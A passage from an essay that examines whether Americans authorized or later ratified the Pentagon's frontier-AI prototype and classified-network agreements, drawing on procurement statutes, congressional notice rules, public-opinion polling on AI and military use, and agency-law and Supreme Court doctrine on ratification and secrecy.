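Such a protest can still succeed. In 2018 Oracle challenged the Army's decision to award REAN Cloud, a cloud-computing company, a production agreement that followed from a prototype. GAO sided with Oracle because the original agreement had not provided for follow-on production and REAN Cloud had not finished the prototype. Companies have also taken protests to the Court of Federal Claims, whose judges have disagreed about when they can hear these cases.

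A rival company's protest is a poor substitute for a citizen's objection. Oracle wanted the work, or at least a chance to compete for it. No company has an obvious commercial reason to argue that the Pentagon should not buy AI agents from anyone. But protests force agencies to explain themselves to an outsider, so the public learns less when there are fewer protests.

### One percent of the ceiling

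The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each company when it made the award. Any further spending, up to the ceiling, depended on later decisions. The initial commitments to the four companies total just under $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceilings.

By March 31, 2026, OpenAI's record still showed total obligations of $2.0 million. The potential value of the award had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The records can miss money that the Pentagon paid for frontier AI through other agreements, but they don't support the idea that it paid these companies $800 million.

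These small sums weaken one part of the argument for holding citizens responsible, the claim that taxpayers are complicit in the risks of frontier AI because they helped to finance it. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives OpenAI's annualized revenue in June 2025 as $10 billion. At that rate, the company took in $2 million, the amount of the Pentagon's first payment, about every two hours. OpenAI may have gained a valuable customer, but the payment can hardly have determined whether the company trained a new model.

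The award notices describe the purpose of the work only as "warfighting and enterprise domains", while OpenAI gave friendlier examples, such as helping service members and their families get health care. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In these documents, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. The documents also provide for the Pentagon and the companies to exchange information with each other. This is more detail than the award notices gave, but the categories are still broad, and the public got them only in September 2026, more than a year after the awards.

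Even people with the documents could not be sure what the parties had signed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one released document called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI may well be right, but if the government's lawyer could not immediately tell which text was in force, citizens could not have objected to its terms.

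### From prototypes to classified networks

Spending and consequences can grow much larger after the prototype stage. An agency can award follow-on production without another competition if it chose the companies competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, though GAO notes that the Army later cut back the program after technical problems. In 2022 Congress made such awards easier by allowing them even if the agency had not mentioned production in its original request for proposals.

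The Pentagon must notify the defense committees when it awards follow-on production that it expects to cost more than $100 million. For prototypes, the threshold is $500 million, but the notice comes a month before the decision.

By late 2026 newer arrangements had largely overtaken the four prototype agreements. Early in the year, the Pentagon tried to extend the prototype agreements to its classified networks. OpenAI agreed to a classified deployment at the end of February, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that the two sides had already added limits on domestic surveillance. On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

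Anthropic was missing from the list because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use its models. A senior official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that about 90% of the military's classified work with Anthropic's models had moved to other vendors by September. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that, on unclassified systems, OpenAI's and xAI's models had joined Google's on GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon built for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

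The prototypes became the basis of the tools on the classified networks, according to Biddle, but it isn't clear whether the May agreements count as follow-on production under the statute. If they do, and any was likely to cost more than $100 million, the defense committees should have received written notice. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on one of those committees, complained in a July 6 letter to the defense secretary that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details of how it planned to use the tools or what safeguards it had put in place (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and the Pentagon's reasons for choosing Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

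Her letter doesn't prove that the Pentagon broke the notice rule. The agreements may have cost less than $100 million each or been made under a different legal authority, and a notice can satisfy the statute without explaining much. But it is hard to argue that members of Congress authorized the terms when a member responsible for overseeing the Pentagon was still asking to see them two months later.

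### Britain's memoranda

The British government has made a different kind of deal, signing memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda describe shared aims, such as using AI in public services and working together on safety. They are not legally binding and do not commit the government to buy anything. Parliament did not vote on them, but the government published their text.

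So a British citizen could read what ministers had agreed to, although much of it was too vague to object to. An American could learn that the Pentagon had made binding agreements, but had to wait for a lawsuit to see even a redacted version. The British approach is better for public debate if the main decisions come later, when a department buys something under ordinary procurement law. It is worse if the memoranda in practice settle which companies the government will work with, because an important decision would then look like only a statement of intent.

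### What Congress knew

Congress gave the Pentagon the powers that CDAO used. The remaining disagreement is whether Congress knew at the time that officials might use them for something like frontier AI.

There is good evidence that Congress delegated knowingly. It first allowed other transaction agreements in 1989, for one research agency. It later made the power permanent, extended it to the whole Defense Department, and added prototypes and production. In 2017 it told the Pentagon to prefer such agreements for science, technology and prototyping programs where appropriate. In December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, it let lower-level officials approve prototypes costing between $100 million and $500 million. Congress has also set tighter limits when it wanted them. Under another part of the U.S. Code, certain prototype projects can't exceed $10 million, or $50 million with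 special approval and a report to Congress. Congress specified that this limit does not affect the authority under section 4022.

Congress amended section 4022 in December 2025, five months after CDAO announced the awards. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the statute updated to September 2026, shows that Congress replaced "Undersecretary of Defense" with "Under Secretary of Defense" and left the cost thresholds unchanged.

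That amendment could also support the opposite view, that Congress never really considered frontier AI when it made these rules, since correcting the spelling of a job title doesn't show that Congress thought carefully about AI agents. The definition of a prototype that covers commercial technologies became law on December 23, 2022, less than a month after ChatGPT came out, so its drafters can't have been thinking about the contracts that would follow. When Congress did debate military AI, legislation stalled, according to the headline of Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

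The cost thresholds also suggest that Congress had other kinds of projects in mind. They bring in senior officials and the defense committees when a project is expensive. This works fairly well for missiles, because the total cost rises with the number bought. But once a company has adapted an AI model for the military, giving it to another 100,000 people may cost relatively little. An AI system could therefore change how the Pentagon makes decisions without costing enough to trigger a notice to Congress.

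Suppose the house sitter spends $200 on a guard dog. She has kept to the $500 limit, and the couple told her to buy whatever the house needed. But if they were thinking of light bulbs, the dog would surprise them. They authorized her to use her judgment, and a guard dog is arguably a reasonable way to look after a house. Still, it would be odd for her to tell them that they had decided to get a dog.

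American courts draw a similar distinction when agencies regulate. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. General words in an old statute may not be enough. The case concerned rules that an agency imposed on others, and it would be a stretch to apply the doctrine to a department buying its own software. But the reasoning is still relevant to authorization, because it implies that a broad grant of power is weak evidence that Congress chose a particular momentous use of it.

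Both views of Congress are partly right. Congress knowingly let Pentagon officials decide which prototypes to buy and how to buy them, and nothing in the statute excludes AI. That is enough for general authorization, as long as officials followed the rules. For specific authorization, Congress would also have had to consider whether the military should use frontier AI for purposes like those in the contracts, and the laws behind the awards contain little evidence that it did.

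## What polls favoring slower AI development show

Congress left the choice of AI contracts to officials, but pollsters have asked citizens directly what they think of AI, and large majorities want it developed more slowly. Critics of the deals can cite these majorities, but they need more evidence to show that citizens did not authorize a contract. Someone who wants AI developed more slowly may still accept a particular government purchase of it, just as someone who thinks her town is growing too fast may not mind when it buys a snowplow.

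Four questions about AI are easy to confuse: whether it should develop more slowly, whether the government should regulate it more, whether the government should use it, and whether the government should hire particular companies or allow particular military uses. Pollsters have often asked the first two. They have asked about government use less often, and they rarely ask whether an agency should have signed a contract.

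### The pace of development

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults think AI in the United States is developing too quickly, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) think it is developing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, using a panel recruited by random selection rather than from volunteers.

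*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. In it, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

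Few people who favor slower AI development seem to want it to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow it, not stop it. Earlier surveys that simply asked whether people supported or opposed developing AI leaned toward support. *Support for AI Development* (2024) recounts a 2018 survey in which 41% supported it and 22% opposed it, and a weekly survey from 2020 to 2022 in which the average answer never fell on the opposing side. Opinion has soured since, but people can support AI development and still want it to slow down.

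Some polls that appear to be about speed don't measure whether people want AI development slowed. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected. This measures surprise, and some of those respondents may welcome the faster pace.

### Regulation

Similarly large majorities favor more regulation. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% of adults said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so in June and July, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Each wave had about 1,300 respondents, so the rise could be due to chance. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards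 ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found substantial support for regulation in all seven countries it covered, with the United States near the top, and found that political ideology did not shape people's views.

A person can want more regulation without wanting slower development. For example, a law requiring advertisers to label fake videos would hardly delay a new model. Many people who want rules also doubt that the government can write good ones. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well.

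Majority support for AI regulation in these polls is a poor reason to call Executive Order 14409 unauthorized, and it has little bearing on the defense awards. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 48% of adults think the government should test AI systems for safety before release, and 72% think independent experts should. Someone who wants more regulation might therefore welcome the testing in the order and object only that early access to models is voluntary. The defense awards don't regulate anyone, since the Pentagon is acting as a customer.

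### When the question names a price

Polls can overstate support for caution if they don't mention its drawbacks. The Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe gave a drawback for each answer. It asked whether the government should keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents chose keeping the rules by 80% to 9%, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology and had no obvious interest in this result.

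In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted to keep the rules, at least 59% of respondents gave both answers. They may think the country can be careful and still lead, or they may not have considered what they would give up if it couldn't.

A Fox News poll came closer to making registered voters choose between caution and speed. In that poll, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). The AP-NORC poll asked about priorities instead. About 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

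These results suggest that people still prefer caution when a question mentions China, but the wording probably inflates that preference, since hardly anyone will tell a pollster that they favor carelessness. The same problem affects the 2025 Axios Harris poll, in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). A harder question would name a definite loss, such as a Chinese company having the most capable model for two years.

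Mentioning foreign rivals shifts opinion more when the subject is weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous AI weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favor and 32% were against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%. The 3,128 respondents answered between April 25 and May 5, 2025, about ten weeks before the defense awards. An older Brookings survey of internet users found a similar shift in support for developing AI for warfare, from 30% to 45%.

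A defender of the Pentagon's AI contracts can argue that if many people who dislike AI weapons would accept them as a response to a rival, a poll that doesn't mention a rival overstates how much those people would object to the contracts. The Pentagon would still have to show that the rival exists and that the contracts are a sensible response.

### Government and military use

There is little evidence on how the public views ordinary government use of AI, and it mostly covers what people expect rather than what they would allow. In the first wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 24% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on government services over the next ten years, 31% expected a negative effect and 28% expected an equal mixture. These lukewarm expectations don't show that people want federal employees to stop using chatbots.

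Many of the people who think AI is moving too fast use it themselves. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12% did both, and the overlap is probably much larger. Someone who drafts letters with ChatGPT at an insurance company has no obvious reason to object when an employee of the Social Security Administration does the same. Majority opinion on the pace of AI is therefore almost no evidence against GSA's agreement with OpenAI.

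Support for slower AI development is also weak evidence about people's views on military use. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 in the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units with no human involved. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular in every country, but people did not reject military AI in general. The researchers had expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of military uses, but after accounting for other attitudes, they found that these people were more supportive. They suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. People who think a technology is dangerous may be especially unwilling to let only their enemies have it.

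Americans care a good deal about human control over killing. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found that 79% of the 1,976 adults polled on February 25 wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% in each party. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that often warns against heavy regulation, sponsored the survey. In March, the same pollster surveyed 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors safeguards. That survey, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), found that 73% supported requiring a human operator's approval. Two sponsors with different outlooks got similar results, which makes it less likely that either engineered them.

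The public is divided on other military uses of AI, and the wording of the question matters. Quinnipiac University found that 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Respondents split 45% to 44% on the military's use of AI in "surveillance for security purposes". But when Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to track American citizens' communications and movements continuously, 62% said no. People asked about surveillance for security may have pictured a drone over a foreign army, while those asked about tracking citizens were more likely to picture their own phones.

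Whether the defense awards conflict with public opinion depends on what the agents do. Most Americans would object to an agent that kills without a human's approval, but nothing in these polls suggests they would object to one that schedules truck repairs. Because the Pentagon has disclosed only broad categories of use, people can't tell whether the awards include uses that most of them would oppose.

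### The dispute with Anthropic

Pollsters came closest to asking about a particular contract in early 2026, when they asked about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded broader military access to Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Besides the two Morning Consult polls, YouGov (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked who should prevail. Change Research asked this once in general terms and once about the dispute itself.

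| Poll | Sample | For the company's limits | For the military | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 25 | 1,976 adults | 53%: companies may restrict use | 29%: companies must give full access | The rest chose neither |
| YouGov, March 6–9 | Adults | 44%: companies may restrict use | 25%: the military may use AI as it wants | The rest chose neither |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 6–8 | 2,200 adults | 41%: negotiate limits or safeguards | 12%: require the company to allow the uses | 16%: ban the company; 31%: not sure |
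| Change Research, March 8–12, general question | 1,541 registered voters | 42%: the company decides | 17%: the military may use the technology | 23%: work out a compromise |
| Change Research, naming Anthropic and Hegseth | The same voters | 47%: Anthropic | 31%: Hegseth | 21%: not sure |

More people favored limits than unrestricted military use in every version, but only one version produced a majority. In Change Research's poll, support for the military's position nearly doubled when the question named Hegseth. This may be partly because the question no longer offered a compromise and partly because Republicans now knew which side their party was on. Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%, while Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%. YouGov also found the parties on opposite sides, though its question named no person or company.

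Polls that favor slower AI development are only a loose guide to what people think of a particular government deal. Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast, but the parties disagree about what the Pentagon may demand from an AI company. Opinion on that question did vary with people's general view of AI. YouGov found that people who expected AI to harm society sided with the companies by 52% to 18%, while those who expected it to do good were almost evenly split.

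Even these questions covered only the terms on which a company should work for the military, not whether the military should have hired it. A voter who sided with Anthropic may still have approved of the Pentagon paying for Claude.

### How much opinion lies behind an answer

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. So many people switched sides that Converse concluded that a small group held firm views and most of the others were answering more or less at random. He called such answers, which people give only because someone has asked, non-attitudes. Later critics, notably Christopher Achen, blamed much of the instability on vague questions rather than a lack of opinions.

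The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran a version of this test on AI by interviewing 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean the first answers didn't help predict the second. The correlation for how often people said they used AI, which is a question of fact, was only slightly higher, at 0.66. Four months is much shorter than Converse's two years, but people answering at random would have been much less consistent.

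Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the worry either. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68% of adults now call themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025, while optimism about its effects on jobs and the economy has fallen. Another Gallup survey (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it.

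Opinions about particular deals are probably much flimsier. Morning Consult found that 56% of adults had heard "not much" or nothing about the Anthropic dispute. Yet 76% took a side on penalizing the company, with 47% calling it government overreach and 29% calling it necessary for national security. So at least 32% of adults took a side after hearing little or nothing about the dispute. They may still have been applying settled beliefs, such as views about bullying or what soldiers need, to the case the pollster described. But a different description might have led them to the opposite answer.

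Agreement bias makes the poll numbers harder to interpret. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) describes it as a tendency to agree with a statement whatever one thinks. It may explain part of an odd result from a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). Given a choice of answers about the pace of AI, 48.9% of respondents said it was too fast, but 71.0% of the same sample agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." Some people who weren't sure about the pace may have wanted to slow down as a precaution, while others probably agreed regardless of their views.

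Anthis and colleagues also asked about a six-month pause on some AI development. When the question included the arguments for a pause, 69.1% supported it. They then reversed the question to present the critics' view, and that version "elicited 65.9% support". The paper doesn't make clear whether those people supported the pause or the critics' position. If they supported the pause, the framing made little difference, but if they supported the critics' position, most people agreed with whichever side they heard.

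The questions about lethal force allow a more direct comparison. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's poll, 75% agreed that such decisions should involve meaningful human judgment, but only 57% rejected the idea that AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life. The two questions are not exact opposites, so agreement bias may not explain the whole gap. Support for human control is still one of the more reliable findings about military AI, because a majority favored it under both wordings and 46% chose the strongest form of rejection.

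People can tell a pollster that AI regulation is extremely urgent without letting it affect their vote, and hardly anyone chose a candidate because of AI in the 2026 midterms. Officials who look only at the polls could therefore overestimate how much people care, but it would also be wrong to conclude from the election alone that people are content.

### Opinion after hearing both sides

Pollsters can address non-attitudes by giving people information and arguments to consider before asking their opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this in a survey of 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, just after the defense awards. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents read a briefing on each proposal and rated arguments for and against it before deciding.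 Experts from both sides had checked the material. In the questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), respondents read, for example, that some experts fear AI that humans cannot control and that others think this fear is exaggerated.

Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against testing and auditing AI convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. But more people found the arguments in favor convincing, and 79% ended up supporting a government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, compared with 81% in 2024. Most respondents also found it convincing that an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons might give enemies an advantage, but 74% of respondents, and 75% of Republicans, wanted the United States to work for one.

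Support for a treaty is compatible with the Gallup result, in which a majority supported building AI weapons if other countries did so first, though the two may seem to conflict. A treaty would bind rivals too, and a person can want every country to disarm without wanting their own to disarm alone.

The Maryland survey is better evidence of considered opinion than an ordinary poll, though its sample came from volunteer panels and its response rate was 7.9%. It also was not real deliberation. In a deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually picked by lottery, question experts and argue with one another, sometimes over several weekends. The Maryland respondents read alone and never had to answer anyone who disagreed. They also considered rules for AI rather than government contracts.

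### From opposition to missing authorization

Even if most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and the deals speed it up, this does not show that Americans did not authorize the deals. That conclusion also requires some account of why majority opinion matters. Moreover, it is doubtful that a one-dollar chatbot agreement speeds up AI development, and the case is not much stronger for prototype awards that began with $2 million each.

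Unlike voters, poll respondents don't have to live with the result, and they can ask for things that conflict. Officials who tried to obey every poll would have to keep the United States ahead of China, preserve all the safety rules and slow down. When these aims conflict, elected representatives have the job of deciding which to compromise, and they can reasonably depart from what most people say they want. If they couldn't, there would be little reason to have representatives instead of governing by survey. Stilz and Parrish think that citizens authorize the state as a whole, so for them an unpopular decision is an ordinary use of that authority.

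The critic's best reply is that the unfavorable polling has persisted. Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that a representative may act against people's wishes, but should not be persistently at odds with them without a good explanation in terms of their interests. By that standard, one unfavorable poll is no objection to a policy, but years of them, across both parties, put some burden on the government to explain it. Polling on AI regulation looks persistent in this way. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 69% to 74% in a year, Annenberg's held steady through the spring and summer of 2026, and Maryland's barely moved between 2024 and 2025.

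Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. He gave this reason publicly, and it appeals to Americans' interests. It counts as an explanation even if it doesn't persuade everyone, though most voters in the Fox News poll chose caution even when presented with that reason. The government has explained much less about particular military uses. If an agency signed a contract that allowed killing without human approval, against the wishes of most people in both parties, citing competition with China would only begin to explain the decision. Citizens could fairly expect to hear why a human could not stay involved.

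Persistent opposition matters more directly on Lovett and Zuehl's account of joint authorship, because citizens author a policy only if it expresses intentions they share. Polls can't show intentions very well, since someone who says AI is developing too fast may have no plan to do anything about it. But if most people have disliked a policy for years, it is hard to argue that it expresses their shared aims. The polls therefore count against the idea that Americans jointly author a general policy of rapid, lightly regulated AI development. They count less directly against the contracts, which only partly express that policy.

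Opinions about the defense contracts are probably non-attitudes, as a defender might answer, so the critic has no evidence that anyone opposed them. But this doesn't help the defender show that the public authored the contracts, since people who have never formed a view of them did not intend them either.

Polls matter more when a defender claims that the public would have agreed if anyone had asked. That could easily be true of office chatbots, but it is probably false of weapons that kill without human approval, at least unless a rival already has them. Nobody knows whether it is true of most of what the Pentagon might do with AI agents. A pollster could find out more by telling people the size of the awards, the companies involved and the broad categories of use, then asking whether they approve, with "not sure" as an option. The pollster could ask the same people again a year later. If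 70% said no both times, including most Republicans, it would be much harder to believe that the awards reflect what Americans want from their military.

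## Whether silence or later scrutiny can approve a deal

If a poll found tomorrow that most Americans approved of the Pentagon's AI awards, their approval would come more than a year after officials made the awards, but it could still count. In law, a person can ratify an act done in her name by approving it afterward, and the act then binds her as if she had authorized it from the start. If citizens can ratify government acts in the same way, they or their representatives may have ratified the AI deals by finding out about them and letting them continue.

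Ratification, meaning approval after the fact, matters mainly to people who think citizens must specifically authorize a deal. Those who think general authorization is enough have little need for it, because they consider a lawful purchase to be within the state's mandate from the day officials sign it.

### Knowing the material facts

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law on principals and agents by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and law professors. According to *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that the principal wants him to act as he does. If an act lacked this authority, the principal can later give it the same effect by ratifying it.

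Suppose an assistant in an art gallery, who has no power to sell anything, sells a painting for $5,000 in the owner's name. If the owner learns of the sale and deposits the buyer's check, she ratifies the sale. But if she deposits the check thinking it is for framing, she hasn't ratified the sale and can still disown it when she finds out. To ratify an act, a principal, like the owner here, must know the material facts, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable person's decision. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in western states, sets a stricter standard, under which the principal must make a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act, with "full and complete knowledge" of what happened.

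Silence can also ratify an act, but only if the silent person knows about it. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification*, a person tacitly ratifies an obligation if she knows that someone incurred it on her behalf and accepts the benefit. The American Law Institute describes a case in which a marketing company, AC Referral, sent an unlawful advertisement by text message. The plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it, but the court disagreed. Even the company that had hired AC Referral did not know about the texts and knew nothing that should have made it investigate.

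By this standard, most citizens have ratified none of the AI deals, because they have never heard of them. Someone who read GSA's announcement of the one-dollar ChatGPT agreement knew the product, the price and the length of the deal. If she approved of it, she came about as close to ratifying a government contract as an ordinary citizen can. Nobody outside the government and the companies could do the same for the defense awards. The purpose of the agents is surely a material fact, and the public has seen only broad categories and redacted documents.

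The benefits citizens get from the deals are also weak evidence that they approve of them. Suppose a man orders expensive repairs to his aunt's car without authority to do so. She doesn't ratify the repairs by driving the car home from the garage, because her only alternative is to abandon it. Similarly, Americans can't refuse the protection of an army that uses AI, so accepting that protection doesn't show that they approve of the army's AI contracts.

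A principal can, however, choose to approve something knowing that she lacks some of the facts. If the gallery owner, on vacation, says she will accept whatever price her assistant got, she has taken a risk and is bound by the sale. This is a promising argument about Congress, since members who vote for military research money know that the Pentagon hasn't told them everything, and unlike ordinary citizens they can demand to hear more. But an approval has to identify what it covers. The gallery owner accepted one sale, whereas a vote for a research account covers thousands of projects. And Senator Warren was unwilling to remain uninformed about the Pentagon's classified-network agreements, since she asked for their text.

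### When Congress says nothing

Courts have long had to decide what it means when Congress knows what a president is doing and does nothing. The most famous case is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress took no action. The Supreme Court still ruled the seizure unlawful.

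In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential actions by where Congress stands. Courts still use his three categories, which fit the AI deals roughly as follows:

| Position of Congress | Strength of the president's power | Nearest example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| It has authorized the action, expressly or by implication | Greatest | Prototype agreements under section 4022 |
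| It has neither authorized nor forbidden the action | Uncertain | The voluntary framework for early access to new models |
| It opposes the action, expressly or by implication | Weakest | A contract for a use that Congress had banned |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such emergencies. In the uncertain category, he thought congressional inertia might sometimes "enable, if not invite" a president to act. A president who acts because nobody stopped him may be within the law, but that doesn't mean Congress approved what he did.

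Congress's silence can count more toward approval when it has lasted a long time. In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the agreement that freed the hostages in Tehran, partly because presidents had for generations settled claims against foreign governments and Congress had accepted the practice. The Pentagon's purchases of frontier AI are too recent for this argument to help much, and members of Congress can hardly have accepted uses of AI that they don't know about.

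Congress's silence is also hard to interpret because Congress can't easily cancel a deal it opposes. Suppose most members wanted to cancel an AI contract that the president liked. The president could veto their bill, and they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. So 34 senators could keep the contract in place even if the other 66 and the entire House opposed it.

Funding seems to be better evidence of approval than silence, since Congress has to vote for it, but funding an agency doesn't necessarily authorize everything the agency does. In Ex parte Endo (1944), the Supreme Court considered the case of Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen whom the War Relocation Authority held in a camp for Japanese Americans during the Second World War, although the government conceded that she was loyal. One argument for her detention was that Congress had ratified it by funding the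 agency. The Court accepted that Congress can ratify a program this way, but said the appropriation must "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed". Congress had given the agency a lump sum and set nothing aside for detaining loyal citizens, and the Court ordered her release.

The Court took a similar view in Greene v. McElroy (1959). William Greene, an engineer and executive at a defense contractor, lost his security clearance, and then his job, partly because of statements by informants he could not question. The government argued that Congress and the president had acquiesced in these procedures. The Court replied that officials needed explicit authorization for procedures of such doubtful constitutionality, partly because requiring it makes lawmakers consider carefully what they are allowing.

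Both cases involved serious burdens on individual rights, so a court would not demand a special vote before the Pentagon bought software to schedule truck repairs. But if the Pentagon used an AI agent to monitor Americans' messages and argued that Congress had approved this by paying for the agent, Endo would be a good answer, because this money would also have come from a lump sum.

### Secrets that the public has agreed to

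If people must know the material facts to approve a deal, classified uses of AI seem impossible to approve. Thompson (1999) offers a way around this in *Democratic Secrecy*. He notes that some policies a democracy needs would fail if officials made them public, but citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they can't see. He argues that citizens and their representatives should be able to discuss publicly whether a certain kind of secrecy is justified, even if the details stay hidden.

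For example, a city council can vote in public for surprise restaurant inspections. Residents won't know the dates, but they will know about the policy and can campaign to change it. If the health department instead began secret inspections on its own and denied that they existed, residents would have authorized neither the inspections nor the secrecy.

This requires more openness than the shallow secrets in Pasternak's theory, where people need only know that the government hides something of a familiar kind, but it doesn't require full disclosure. Congress doesn't need to know which targets AI agents recommend to debate whether they may recommend targets, or who is under investigation to debate whether they may search Americans' data. Americans evidently have views on such questions, since pollsters get fairly consistent answers about human control over lethal force. So the need to protect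 military operations is a poor reason for keeping the general uses of AI secret.

Some philosophers are more sympathetic to secrecy. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that the usual grounds for a right to government information, human rights and democratic citizenship, also limit that right. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* draws on the old idea that authority is content-independent. A soldier, for example, should normally follow a lawful order because of who gave it, not because she agrees with it. If the state's decisions have authority for a similar reason, hiding them need not remove it. This argument would support general authorization more than specific authorization, which depends on somebody having approved the deal itself.

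### The seven-page framework

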